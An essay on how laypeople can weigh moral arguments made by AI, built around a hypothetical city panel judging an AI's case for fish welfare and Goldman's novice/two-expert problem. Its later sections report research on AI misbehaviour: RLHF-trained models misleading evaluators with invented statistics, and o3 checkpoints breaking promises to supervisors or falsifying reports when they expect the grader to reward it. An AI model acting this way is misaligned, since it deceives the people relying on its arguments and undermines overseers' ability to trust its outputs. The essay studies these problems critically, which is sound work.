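# Persuasiveness and soundness when laypeople judge moral arguments made by AI

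## The layperson's problem and the cue Goldman proposed

Nobody can check more than a small part of what experts tell them. A patient cannot independently test a diagnosis, and a juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell cannot redo their calculations. Philosophers who study knowledge call such a person a novice, meaning someone who must rely on others to settle the disputed question. A novice will often lean toward a claim if an expert seems to defend it well. Whether that is reasonable depends on how reliably arguments that seem good have true conclusions. The worry that an argument can seem good when its conclusion is false dates back to Plato.

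The same question now arises about arguments that AI systems produce. Large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a user, can argue at length about medicine, law and ethics, and on many subjects they can draw on far more material than the reader can. People may have to decide whether to act on the moral arguments these models produce.

In a hypothetical case, a city uses an AI system to advise its school and hospital kitchens on what to buy. The advice already takes into account the suffering of pigs, cattle and other mammals, along with price and nutrition. The system now argues that its advice should give the suffering of farmed fish the same weight as that of mammals. Twelve citizens, none of whom is a biologist or moral philosopher or has time to become one, must approve or reject the change.

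The decision matters because fish farming is so large. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) combined production tonnages with estimated fish weights at slaughter, and estimated that farms killed about 124 billion fish for food in 2019. The range is wide, from 78 to 171 billion, but the central figure is well above the 80 billion for farmed birds and mammals.

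The system's case rests partly on fish biology, which Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) review in *Fish welfare in a changing world*. Some bony fish have nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to extreme heat, hard pressure and harmful chemicals, and these behave much as they do in mammals. Fish injected with an irritant such as acetic acid may breathe faster, stop feeding and change their posture. Painkillers such as morphine and lidocaine reduce these changes, more so at larger doses. Fish also trade off avoiding pain against hunger or the company of other fish, which is hard to explain as a mere reflex. Critics object that fish lack a cerebral cortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which they consider essential for conscious pain. The reviewers reply that the pallium, a region of the fish forebrain, is the cortex's evolutionary counterpart and also takes part in memory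 and emotion. They concede that the evidence is still limited and that researchers have replicated very few of the studies across species.

A citizen on the panel can follow that paragraph, but following it does not enable anyone to tell whether the critics or the reviewers are right.

### Valid, sound and persuasive arguments

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are gold objects, and all gold objects are time machines, so all toasters are time machines. Both premises are false, but anyone who accepted them would have to accept the conclusion. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are also true. For example, all trout are fish, and no fish is a mammal, so no trout is a mammal. The conclusion of a sound argument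 is always true, which is why someone making a decision would want to know whether an argument is sound.

Persuasiveness is something else: how far an argument moves its hearers toward its conclusion. Here is one that could move a good many people. In humans, conscious pain depends on the cerebral cortex; fish have no cerebral cortex; so fish feel no pain. It is short, it appeals to anatomy, and a hearer may well accept both premises. But the conclusion does not follow, because some other structure might do in fish what the cortex does in people. A parallel argument makes the gap easier to see. In humans, taking in oxygen depends on lungs; trout have no lungs; so trout take in no oxygen. (Scientists who doubt that fish feel pain have fuller arguments than this one. The short version is the one most likely to reach a panel.)

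Finding the gap removes one reason to believe that fish feel no pain, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who already accepts the conclusion can easily miss the flaw. For example, "All popes live in the Vatican, John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope" had true premises and a true conclusion in that pope's lifetime, but it is invalid. It has the same form as an argument that the Earth is a basketball because both are round.

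In its simplest form, the AI system's argument to the panel has two premises: farmed fish, like mammals, can suffer, and if two animals can both suffer, equally intense suffering matters equally in either. The conclusion is that equally intense suffering matters equally in a farmed fish and in a mammal. A careful citizen could confirm that this argument is valid but could not easily confirm that it is sound. Experiments support the first premise but do not guarantee it, so somebody has to judge how strong the support is. The second premise is a moral principle, which no measurement of fish can establish. Rey Planellas and colleagues make the general point that facts about welfare do not by themselves determine how we should act, and they describe ethical schools that disagree about such principles. Some ethicists hold that only the animals' feelings should count. Others hold that what we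 owe an animal depends on our relation to it, with stronger duties toward those we have domesticated or captured, and others put the protection of natural biodiversity first.

An argument's persuasiveness varies with its audience, but its soundness does not. In Plato's *Gorgias* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking, boasts that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor even about health. Socrates gets him to agree that this holds only before a crowd of people who do not know medicine. So a speaker without knowledge can beat a speaker who has it when the listeners lack it too. Socrates then asks whether an orator who knows nothing of justice could likewise seem, to people who also know nothing of it, to know more than someone who does. Gorgias answers that a pupil who lacked this knowledge would learn it from him, which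 does not settle whether an audience could tell an orator who knows justice from one who does not.

### The novice and the two experts

Plato also raised the problem from the listener's side in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson lacks the expert's reasons for believing what the expert says, so the layperson's trust is blind, though it may yield knowledge.

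Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this went too far, and later writers have mostly built on his treatment. He focuses on cases where two putative experts contradict each other. Some philosophers hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is some reason not to, but that principle doesn't help a hearer choose between two speakers who cannot both be right. Goldman therefore asks whether novices, while remaining novices, can be justified in finding one of the two more credible, and if so, on what evidence. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem.

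Goldman's novice is a person who either has no opinions in the field or lacks the confidence to use them in deciding between the experts. Scientists judging other scientists, unlike the novice, can start from their own views of the subject and see who agrees. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and must choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. The question is whether similar checks exist when a speaker claims to have worked something out rather than seen it.

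Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large body of true beliefs about a field, much larger than most people's, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether fish suffer, from its secondary ones, such as which studies exist and what leading researchers have made of them. A person could master every paper on fish pain and still be largely wrong about whether fish suffer. Goldman would call such a person an expert only in a weak sense. A language model trained on much of the published literature could easily be an expert in this weak sense, but the twelve citizens need to know whether it is one in the strong sense.

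Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, asks whether the framework can apply to machines. Most philosophers define testimony as something a speaker intends, and Bell presumes that present AI systems have no intentions, so he calls them "pseudoexperts". Laypeople must still choose between them when they conflict, which the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell proposes to model an AI system as if it were a human testifier, use what philosophers have learned about human testimony, and watch for places where the likeness fails. This approach seems sensible for the panel, because the citizens don't have to decide whether the system has a mind before asking whether its performance in argument is a sign that its conclusion is true.

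Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's;
- agreement from further experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two experts by other experts, including formal credentials;
- signs that an expert has an interest in the outcome or a bias about it;
- the experts' past records of getting things right, which he thinks may be the novice's best source.

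Only the first draws on the content of the dispute. It is also the one a panel has as soon as an AI system starts to argue.

### What a novice can take from an argument

An expert who only announces a conclusion gives the novice nothing of this first kind. At the other extreme, the novice watches two experts hold a full debate, or reads a detailed account of it. Goldman is concerned with cases closer to this second extreme, and he begins by sorting the statements a novice will hear.

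Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to judge them. Most people cannot judge the esoteric statement "The dorsomedial pallium may be homologous to the basolateral amygdala" because they do not understand the words. "Morphine reduces a fish's reaction to an injection of acid" is also esoteric, but its meaning is clear and a citizen just has no means of checking it. The second kind is more likely to mislead, because a listener who understands a sentence can easily feel able to assess it. A panel member can, however, use everyday experience to judge an exoteric statement such as "a dog that somebody has kicked will keep away from that person".

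Goldman presumes that a large share of the premises and intermediate steps in an expert's argument are esoteric statements. This makes it hard for a novice to gain what he calls direct argumentative justification, in which a hearer is justified in believing a conclusion because they are justified in accepting the premises and in thinking that the premises strongly support it. A novice is usually not justified in accepting the premises and is badly placed to judge the support, especially when two experts disagree about it. Novices also tend not to know what further facts might undermine the argument, or how those facts might be answered.

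In what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification, the novice draws a conclusion about the experts from how they perform. Someone with direct justification could say, "Given these premises, which I have good reason to accept, the conclusion is probably true." Someone with indirect justification would say, "Given how she handled that argument, she probably knows more than he does, so she is probably right." The second person does not share the expert's reasons, but has a reason to think they are good, or at least better than the other expert's. Goldman does not say that novices always have such reasons or come by them easily, but he thinks Hardwig passed over this possibility too quickly.

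### One side answers everything, the other nothing

Goldman calls the relevant kind of performance dialectical superiority. The first expert offers at least an apparent rebuttal whenever the second presents evidence, but the second never manages to rebut the first expert's evidence.

Suppose the city brings in a second AI system to argue against the change. The opponent says that fish have no cortex, and the advocate replies that the pallium is its counterpart. The opponent says that an injured fish reacts only by reflex, and the advocate cites the experiments with morphine and the trade-offs against hunger. When the opponent objects that researchers have replicated few of these studies across species, the advocate answers that this limits what anyone can claim about untested species but doesn't undermine the results for the tested ones. The advocate then adds that fish learn to fear a light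 that comes before an electric shock, which suggests that they anticipate pain. The opponent repeats that fish have no cortex. The advocate describes nociceptors and their similarity to those of mammals, and the opponent changes the subject to the price of salmon.

The citizens cannot tell whether any of the advocate's answers is correct, because what the pallium does is still esoteric to them after the debate. But they can see that the advocate had an answer each time and the opponent had none. Goldman says that an expert who does this seems to be doing better in "formal" dialectical terms, and that a novice may reasonably take this as an indicator of superior expertise on the question.

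The reasoning has two steps. The first is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. The best explanation for why the advocate answered every point while the opponent answered none is that the advocate has better information, a better method for using it, or both. The second step is to infer from this greater expertise that the advocate's conclusion is more likely to be true. The first step can fail because another explanation might fit just as well, for instance that the opponent was a weak program with a good case. The second can fail because the expertise might be of the weak kind, a thorough command of the literature and its standard replies, which the advocate could have and still be wrong about fish.

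Goldman describes only the extreme case and gives no rule for a debate in which one side answers six of eight points and the other answers four. The cue also favours neither side when both answer every point, as one might expect of two evenly matched systems.

Goldman also calls the indicator "non-conclusive" and says that he does not mean "merely greater debating skill". Someone may have an answer because they know the subject or because they are good at producing answers, and the two can look alike to an audience. The cue is useful to the extent that knowledge of the subject explains the pattern. Critics doubt that a novice can tell whether it does. Thomas Grundmann, in an essay also titled *Experts*, thinks the cue has no substantial weight, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack their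 skill.

Goldman is even more cautious about an expert's manner. An expert who responds quickly and smoothly may have met the rival's points before and worked out replies, so speed and polish could be additional signs of mastery. He considers them far more tenuous than the pattern of rebuttal, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and he concludes that the proper use of indirect justification is "a very delicate matter". In a footnote he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and still is in adversarial courts. Speed and polish are even weaker signs in a language model, because it can answer unfamiliar objections as quickly and smoothly as familiar ones, whereas a human expert's hesitation can show that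 an objection is new to them.

### Why the cue needs a rival

Dialectical superiority is a relation between two arguers. Novices can also use a looser cue, apparent quality, which is how good an argument seems to a hearer, with or without a rival arguer. Grundmann's essay helps to keep the two cues apart because he distinguishes whether a speaker is a real expert from which of two experts is better. One might hold that anyone who is good enough at raising and answering objections is probably an expert, or that whoever does this better than a rival is probably the better expert. Goldman's example supports only the second claim.

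Grundmann also explains why a novice cannot simply go by which argument is more convincing. Laypeople often have no idea what to think about a specialized topic, and when they do form a view, what they find convincing does not correlate with the truth, since many true scientific theories strike them as completely counterintuitive. A layperson who relies on what seems convincing is also using their own judgment on a subject where, in Grundmann's view, they ought to defer. He treats this as an attempt at direct justification by someone not equipped for it. The citizen who says "I read the argument and it convinced me" has tried to assess the case for fish on its merits, perhaps without noticing how much of it was esoteric.

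Suppose the city never brought in the opponent, and the twelve citizens simply read a four-page case from the advocate. The case is orderly, cites experiments, and answers each of the five objections it raises. But the advocate chose those objections and was free to leave out a sixth that it could not answer, so its case can look dialectically superior even if it isn't. The citizens could ask their own questions, some of them awkward for the advocate, but out-arguing novices would only confirm what was already assumed, that the advocate knows the subject better than they do.

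Goldman's cue requires a rival speaker, but citizens can hear both sides and still not use it. They could vote for whichever side they found clearer, or whose examples they remembered, without considering who had answered what. They would then be comparing the speakers' apparent quality. To use the narrower cue, they have to track whether each side met the other's evidence with at least a purported rebuttal, or instead repeated itself or changed the subject. This takes some understanding of what was said, though much less than judging whether the rebuttals were good. If nine of the twelve report afterwards that the advocate "made a strong case", the city has learned about apparent quality. It would learn about dialectical superiority if they could identify which evidence the advocate answered and which the opponent left unanswered.

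## Working out how much a winning argument should count

Suppose the city does bring in an opponent, and the twelve citizens, after keeping careful track, agree that the advocate answered every point about fish and the opponent answered none. Goldman would let them count this in the advocate's favor, but he doesn't say how much. A citizen who started out undecided could reasonably ask whether to become 52% or 95% confident that the advocate is right.

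### The likelihood ratio

Goldman supplies a tool for this later in the same essay, where he asks how much it adds when a second expert agrees with the first. There he treats the novice as someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. Under that rule, the size of the change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. He does not apply it to dialectical superiority, but the extension is simple:

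likelihood ratio = P(a side seems better if it is right) / P(a side seems better if it is wrong)

To use the ratio, a citizen writes a starting belief as odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. With a ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 1, which is a belief of about 67%. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief at 50%. With a ratio of 0.7, the odds become 0.7 to 1 and the belief falls to about 41%. Winning the argument is then evidence against the winner, which happens whenever an audience prefers the wrong side more often than the right one.

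The bottom half of the fraction, the chance that the advocate would win if it were wrong, is easy to overlook. Suppose a citizen sees the advocate win an argument about fish and thinks it had a 95% chance of winning if it was right. If it also had a 95% chance of winning if it was wrong, the ratio is 1 and the win should not change anyone's mind.

Starting beliefs matter too. A citizen who gave the proposal a 20% chance of being right begins at odds of 1 to 4, and a ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Two citizens with different starting beliefs could therefore agree about how the debate went and how much it should count, and still vote differently.

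### What happens when the two steps are chained

Goldman's inference runs from performance to expertise and then from expertise to a true conclusion, and each step has its own chance of going wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the better performer is the one who knows more, and *q* the probability that the one who knows more is right. Assume that exactly one side is right, and that being right gives a speaker no help in the argument beyond what knowledge gives. The better performer can then be right in two ways. It may know more, in a case where the more knowledgeable side is right, or it may know less, in a case where the more knowledgeable side is wrong. Adding these gives the probability *a* that the better performer is right:

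*a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.75, *a* is 0.60 + 0.05, or 0.65, so two fairly good inferences combine into a rather weak one. The formula is equivalent to *a* − ½ = 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), so if either *p* or *q* is one half, *a* is also one half, however good the other step is. An advocate could know far more about fish than its opponent, and show it, but its victory would still be no evidence that its side was right if its knowledge had no influence on which side it took.

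One of the assumptions could fail in a way that helps the citizens. A speaker on the wrong side has to defend false claims, so it may run out of answers against a competent rival even if both are equally knowledgeable. Where that happens, the winner is right more often than the formula predicts. Only experiments can settle whether it happens often enough to matter.

### From a judge's accuracy to a ratio

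Experiments on judging arguments usually report accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge sided with the right answer. Accuracy can be converted into a likelihood ratio if each side was equally likely to be right before anyone spoke and the judge wrongly prefers each side equally often. If accuracy is *a*, a side then seems better with probability *a* when it is right and 1 − *a* when it is wrong, so the ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*). Accuracy of 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, the 65% from the example above gives about 1.9, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9.

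Both conditions matter. When an audience leans toward one side, a win for the other side is much better evidence. Suppose most of the citizens find it hard to take fish seriously. They prefer the opponent 90% of the time when the opponent is right, and 50% of the time when the advocate is right. If each side is right half the time, their accuracy is 70%, and the formula gives a ratio of 2.3 whoever wins. But a win for the opponent should count for only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, because these citizens often prefer the opponent even when the advocate is right. A win for the advocate should count for 0.5/0.1, or 5, because they rarely prefer the advocate when the opponent is right.

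### A market for seeming right

American courts already use something like the citizens' panel, and Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, argues that the practice violates the legal system's own values. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a proposal to let a dozen nonmathematicians hear both groups and decide. There is good reason to distrust that procedure, yet juries do something very close to it when scientific witnesses contradict each other. Jurors who cannot assess the science go by credentials, reputation and demeanor, and he calls the resulting choices "epistemically arbitrary". He thinks they would have to understand the aims and methods of science to do better, which most jurors don't.

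Brewer's remark about a market for demeanor, which Goldman reports in his footnote, also explains how a useful sign can lose its value. A confident manner may at first be a decent sign of knowledge, because people who know a subject tend to be at ease with it. Once litigants notice that juries respond to confidence, they pay for confident witnesses and for coaching. The side with the bad case has at least as much reason to pay as the side with the good one. When both have paid, confidence is equally likely whether a witness is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. An answer to every objection is harder to buy than a confident manner, but litigants can pay for rehearsed answers too.

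Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* starts from the same predicament, that the division of labor leaves everyone knowing a tiny fraction of what there is to know. Levy cites Guerrero for the point that rebuttals a layperson finds smooth and convincing show familiarity with the issues and rhetorical ability, not genuine expertise. On Levy's account, dialectical superiority only separates speakers who are unfamiliar with an issue, or unskilled in argument, from those who are more skilled and smoother. He has climate change in mind, where industry's paid defenders can reply as readily as any scientist. If skilled debaters did beat experts who are unskilled at debate "every single time", as he expects, the ratio could easily be below 1.

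Levy extends the argument to all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert rules on a question outside their own field, as when a virologist decides whether a lockdown is worth its economic costs. Such judgments are unreliable despite the expert's training, and Levy thinks a novice choosing between experts is in no better position. In practice, he says, people use Goldman's kinds of evidence to extend trust they already have. Two people may both check credentials conscientiously, yet one will trust a university's professors and the other a dissident institute's fellows, because each already trusts the institution. So checking this evidence cannot give well-placed trust to someone who lacks it.

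His remedy is to improve the environment in which people choose whom to believe, so that reliable sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that grew up when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on knowing each other. For the city, this would mean spending less effort on teaching citizens to score debates and more on controlling which systems and sources can address them.

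### The case for Goldman

Goldman, however, claimed only that the cue is a non-conclusive indicator, and a ratio of 1.2 would fit that description. Levy grants that the cue picks out speakers who have little familiarity with an issue, which is often worth knowing. He also concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree on. For instance, the advocate and the opponent may both accept that morphine changes how injured fish behave and disagree only about why. He allows too that extending trust from old cases to new ones has some value.

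The cue also favors neither side when two polished debaters each have a reply to everything, so in many of the cases that worry him, a novice would draw no conclusion from it. The damaging case is a trained advocate with a bad argument facing a real expert who debates poorly.

How much a winning argument should count depends on how often the loser is an expert who argues badly. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which one side answered everything and the other nothing. In 70 of them the loser did not know the subject, and the winner was right in 56. In the other 30 the loser was an expert who argued badly, and the winner was right in only 6. Overall, the winner was right in 62 disputes and wrong in 38, a ratio of about 1.6. If those rates stay the same but 70 of the losers are experts who argue badly, the winner is right in only 38 disputes and the ratio drops to about 0.6. Goldman and Levy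 can therefore both be right, if each is describing a different mix of disputes.

Levy takes his examples from disputes that have lasted for years, which are a biased sample because both sides have learned to answer questions. If a crank cannot answer the first question at a public meeting, the dispute may end that evening and philosophers will not write about it. A novice who meets a new disagreement, before either side has had time or money to prepare, could reasonably give the cue more weight than Levy allows.

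This defense seems right for disputes between people, but it doesn't help the panel much. A capable AI system can have a reply ready for every standard objection the first time anyone asks, without years of preparation, so even a new question can have the features of an old one.

### How a capable AI can break each step

We can infer expertise from a speaker's performance only if superior knowledge of the question best explains the pattern of rebuttal. With a human speaker it often does, since few people can give relevant answers about the fish forebrain for an hour without having studied it. A capable language model can give a relevant answer to almost any objection on almost any subject, and can do so for either side. This general skill explains its performance, so the citizens need not suppose that it also has the truth about fish. If the city uses two copies of one model as advocate and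 opponent, neither copy knows more than the other, so a difference in their performance cannot reflect a difference in expertise. One copy might still run out of answers, but for some other reason, such as luck or the weakness of its case.

Inferring truth from expertise assumes that the speaker's knowledge led to the speaker's conclusion. That is a fair assumption about a biologist who came to believe that fish suffer after studying them for twenty years, but a poor one about a lawyer, who argues for whoever the client is. An AI system can be in the lawyer's position without citizens knowing it, because its operator can assign it a conclusion in a written instruction they never see. If the operator chose the conclusion by tossing a coin, *q* is one half and the quality of the argument carries no information about which side is right. The system may also have settled on its conclusion because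 people like hearing it.

Neither failure requires an intent to deceive. Both can come from post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Raters can reward only what seems good to them. In a common version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to imitate these ratings, then adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly.

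### Training that raised approval without raising correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this ordinary kind of training makes a model more convincing without making it more often right. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and are long out of date, but the experiment still demonstrates the mechanism clearly. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The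 researchers knew the right answers and paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, while the models' correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at judging the outputs. The table gives their accuracy before and after training, and the likelihood ratio each figure would imply if half the outputs were correct and errors were symmetric. Neither condition probably held exactly, so the ratios are rough.

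| Task and source of the reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied ratio before | Implied ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 59.2% | 51.8% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the first setup, evaluators would have been right more often if they had reversed their judgments. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which they approved wrong answers, shows why. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after. Carelessness does not explain the increase, because the evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

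The wrong answers were better constructed after training. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or cited invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, they followed one line of argument, and the invented evidence looked relevant. One argument included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and they passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote.

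Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, without human ratings. Correctness rose, and the increase in mistaken approval was much smaller. But on the reading task, the explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. So a model can argue badly for a right answer or well for a wrong one, depending partly on what its developers rewarded.

Each evaluator saw one argument and no reply to it, so the experiment measured apparent quality, not dialectical superiority. An opponent might have pointed out that the statistics were invented, and evaluators given more than three minutes might have noticed this themselves. The result shows that ordinary training can push the ratio for a one-sided argument down to 1 or below, but for these reasons it does not refute Goldman.

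### Models that side with their grader

The experiment by Wen and colleagues concerns how well a model argues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to how a model chooses which side to argue: whether it does what its users or developers want or what it expects its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, to reward. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, because they behave alike when a good grader rewards what the developers want.

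To separate them, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

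The models were checkpoints, copies saved at different points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, produced the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' average tendency to follow the grader's preference grew during training, while how they weighed the other authorities against each other changed comparatively little.

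This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and nobody asked these models for a moral argument. Safety training might also have changed the result. Still, it shows that whether a model is honest can depend heavily on what it predicts its evaluator will reward, and that this dependence can grow with training. The same problem probably extends to conclusions in ethics, where graders have much less to check against.

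Goldman calls a follower a "non-discriminating reflector" of a leader if the follower is just as likely to adopt the leader's opinion when it is false as when it is true. The follower's agreement then adds nothing to the evidence that the leader's opinion already provides. Goldman was writing about people, but a system that takes whichever side its raters favor is a non-discriminating reflector of the raters. If the raters liked advice that showed compassion for neglected animals, the system would use everything it knew about nociceptors and morphine to argue for the fish, but the citizens would still be hearing the raters' opinion, only with better references. If the raters preferred not to feel guilty about eating fish, the system would use the same knowledge to argue for the other side.

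### The agent score difference

A direct way to measure the problem is to let the same system argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and compare how far a judge believes it each time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned this into a score for methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Call the probability that the judge gives to the true answer, after hearing the system argue for it, *p*(true). Call the probability that the judge gives to the false answer, after hearing the system argue for that one instead, *p*(false). The agent score difference is then

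log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

In one example, the judge's belief in the answer being argued for is 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it is lying. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities add to more than 1 because the judge hears each argument separately and leans toward whichever answer it hears argued for. A score of zero means the agent gains nothing by telling the truth, and a negative score means it does better by lying.

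Undoing the logarithm gives 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If we read the judge's probabilities as the chance that the system persuades a listener, this is again the likelihood ratio, with persuasion as the evidence. A ratio of 1.33 should move a person from 50% to only about 57%, so a judge who ends up 80% sure is far too confident. When two identical systems debate each other and speak simultaneously, the judge hears both sides in the same debate, so *p*(false) equals 1 − *p*(true). Undoing the logarithm then gives *p*(true)/(1 − *p*(true)), which has the same form as the conversion from accuracy.

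Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer this score to the judge's accuracy because accuracy can be high even when the judge contributes nothing. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to say. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time when left to choose, so this judge would be right equally often. But the judge would have believed the wrong answer just as completely, so the agent score difference is zero. If the fish advocate belongs to a family of systems with a good record, the citizens may have reason to trust it because of that record, but not because they can tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

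They tried the measure on 100 such problems. The judge was the small model GPT-4o-mini, and the agents were stronger models, some with calculators, instructed to argue for a given answer whether or not it was correct. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after reading a one-sided argument. In consultancy, where the judge could question a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, the judge's score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. In debate, where two AI systems argued for opposite answers, the judge scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a modest gain over judging alone.

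The consultancy result counts against the idea that the citizens could protect themselves by asking the advocate questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the exchange gave the agent more opportunity to manipulate the judge. But the experiment used few problems and a single AI judge, so it can't show how twelve people would fare.

Computing the score requires knowing which answer is true. For a claim such as "painkillers reduce an injured fish's reactions", the city could have the advocate argue both for and against it, then compare the citizens' beliefs with the published experiments. There is no agreed answer on whether equal suffering matters equally in a fish and a pig, so the city could not compute a score for that principle.

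## Sorting the parts of a moral argument a layperson can check

The system's argument relies on claims that the city could test against published experiments, and on a moral principle that it could not. Citizens who give a single verdict on the whole argument therefore mix judgments they can make well with others they can't. They would do better to divide the argument into parts and ask who could check each one.

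### Four parts of the fish argument

A moral argument for doing something has factual premises, moral premises and an inference from those premises to a conclusion. It also leaves out considerations that might have changed the decision.

| Part | In the fish argument | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Farmed fish can suffer | Fish biologists; citizens mostly at second hand | Repeat the experiments, or look up the studies the system cites |
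| Moral premises | Equally intense suffering matters equally in any animal | No agreed authority, though citizens have views of their own | Try the principle on other cases |
| Inference | From these premises to equal weight for fish in the city's advice | People trained in logic; citizens with some effort | Look for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion false |
| Omissions | What the kitchens would serve instead of fish | People with other knowledge or interests | Ask them what else would change the decision |

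Most of the factual premises are esoteric in Goldman's sense, but a citizen or a city clerk can still do some easy checks. Anyone with access to a library can find out whether a cited paper exists and whether it reports that lidocaine calmed injured fish, though this would not show whether fish consciously suffer. Checking sources this way would probably have exposed the made-up economic statistics that convinced an evaluator in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

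The inference can go wrong over the words "the same weight". The moral premise gives equal weight to equally intense suffering, but one fish may not count for as much as one pig, because a trout's pain may be much less intense. Suppose a kitchen can get the same amount of meat from one pig or from 300 trout. If each trout suffers a hundredth as much as the pig over its life, the trout together suffer three times as much as the pig. If each suffers a thousandth as much, they together suffer less than a third as much. Under the same moral premise, pork is the better purchase in the first case and trout in the second. A citizen can notice this without knowing any biology, and can ask the system what it assumed about how much each animal suffers.

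An argument can leave out a fact that undermines one of its premises, such as a failed attempt to repeat the morphine experiments. It can also leave out a fact that shows the conclusion doesn't settle what to do. The citizens, for example, might agree that equal suffering matters equally but still vote against the change after learning that the kitchens would replace fish with chicken from crowded sheds. Neither fact would make a valid argument invalid, because adding a premise never does. Nobody has a complete list of what an argument leaves out, but a hospital dietitian and a fish farmer will probably each think of something the other would miss.

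Some sentences belong in two rows of the table. "Crowded tanks are cruel" both describes what crowding does to fish and condemns it. The citizens can ask the system to state the two claims separately, so that no one mistakes a biologist's agreement with the description for agreement with the condemnation.

### Judging whether the conclusion follows

People tend to judge an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. This bias can distort how citizens judge the inference, even though that looks like the part they could best check unaided, since validity depends on neither biology nor ethics.

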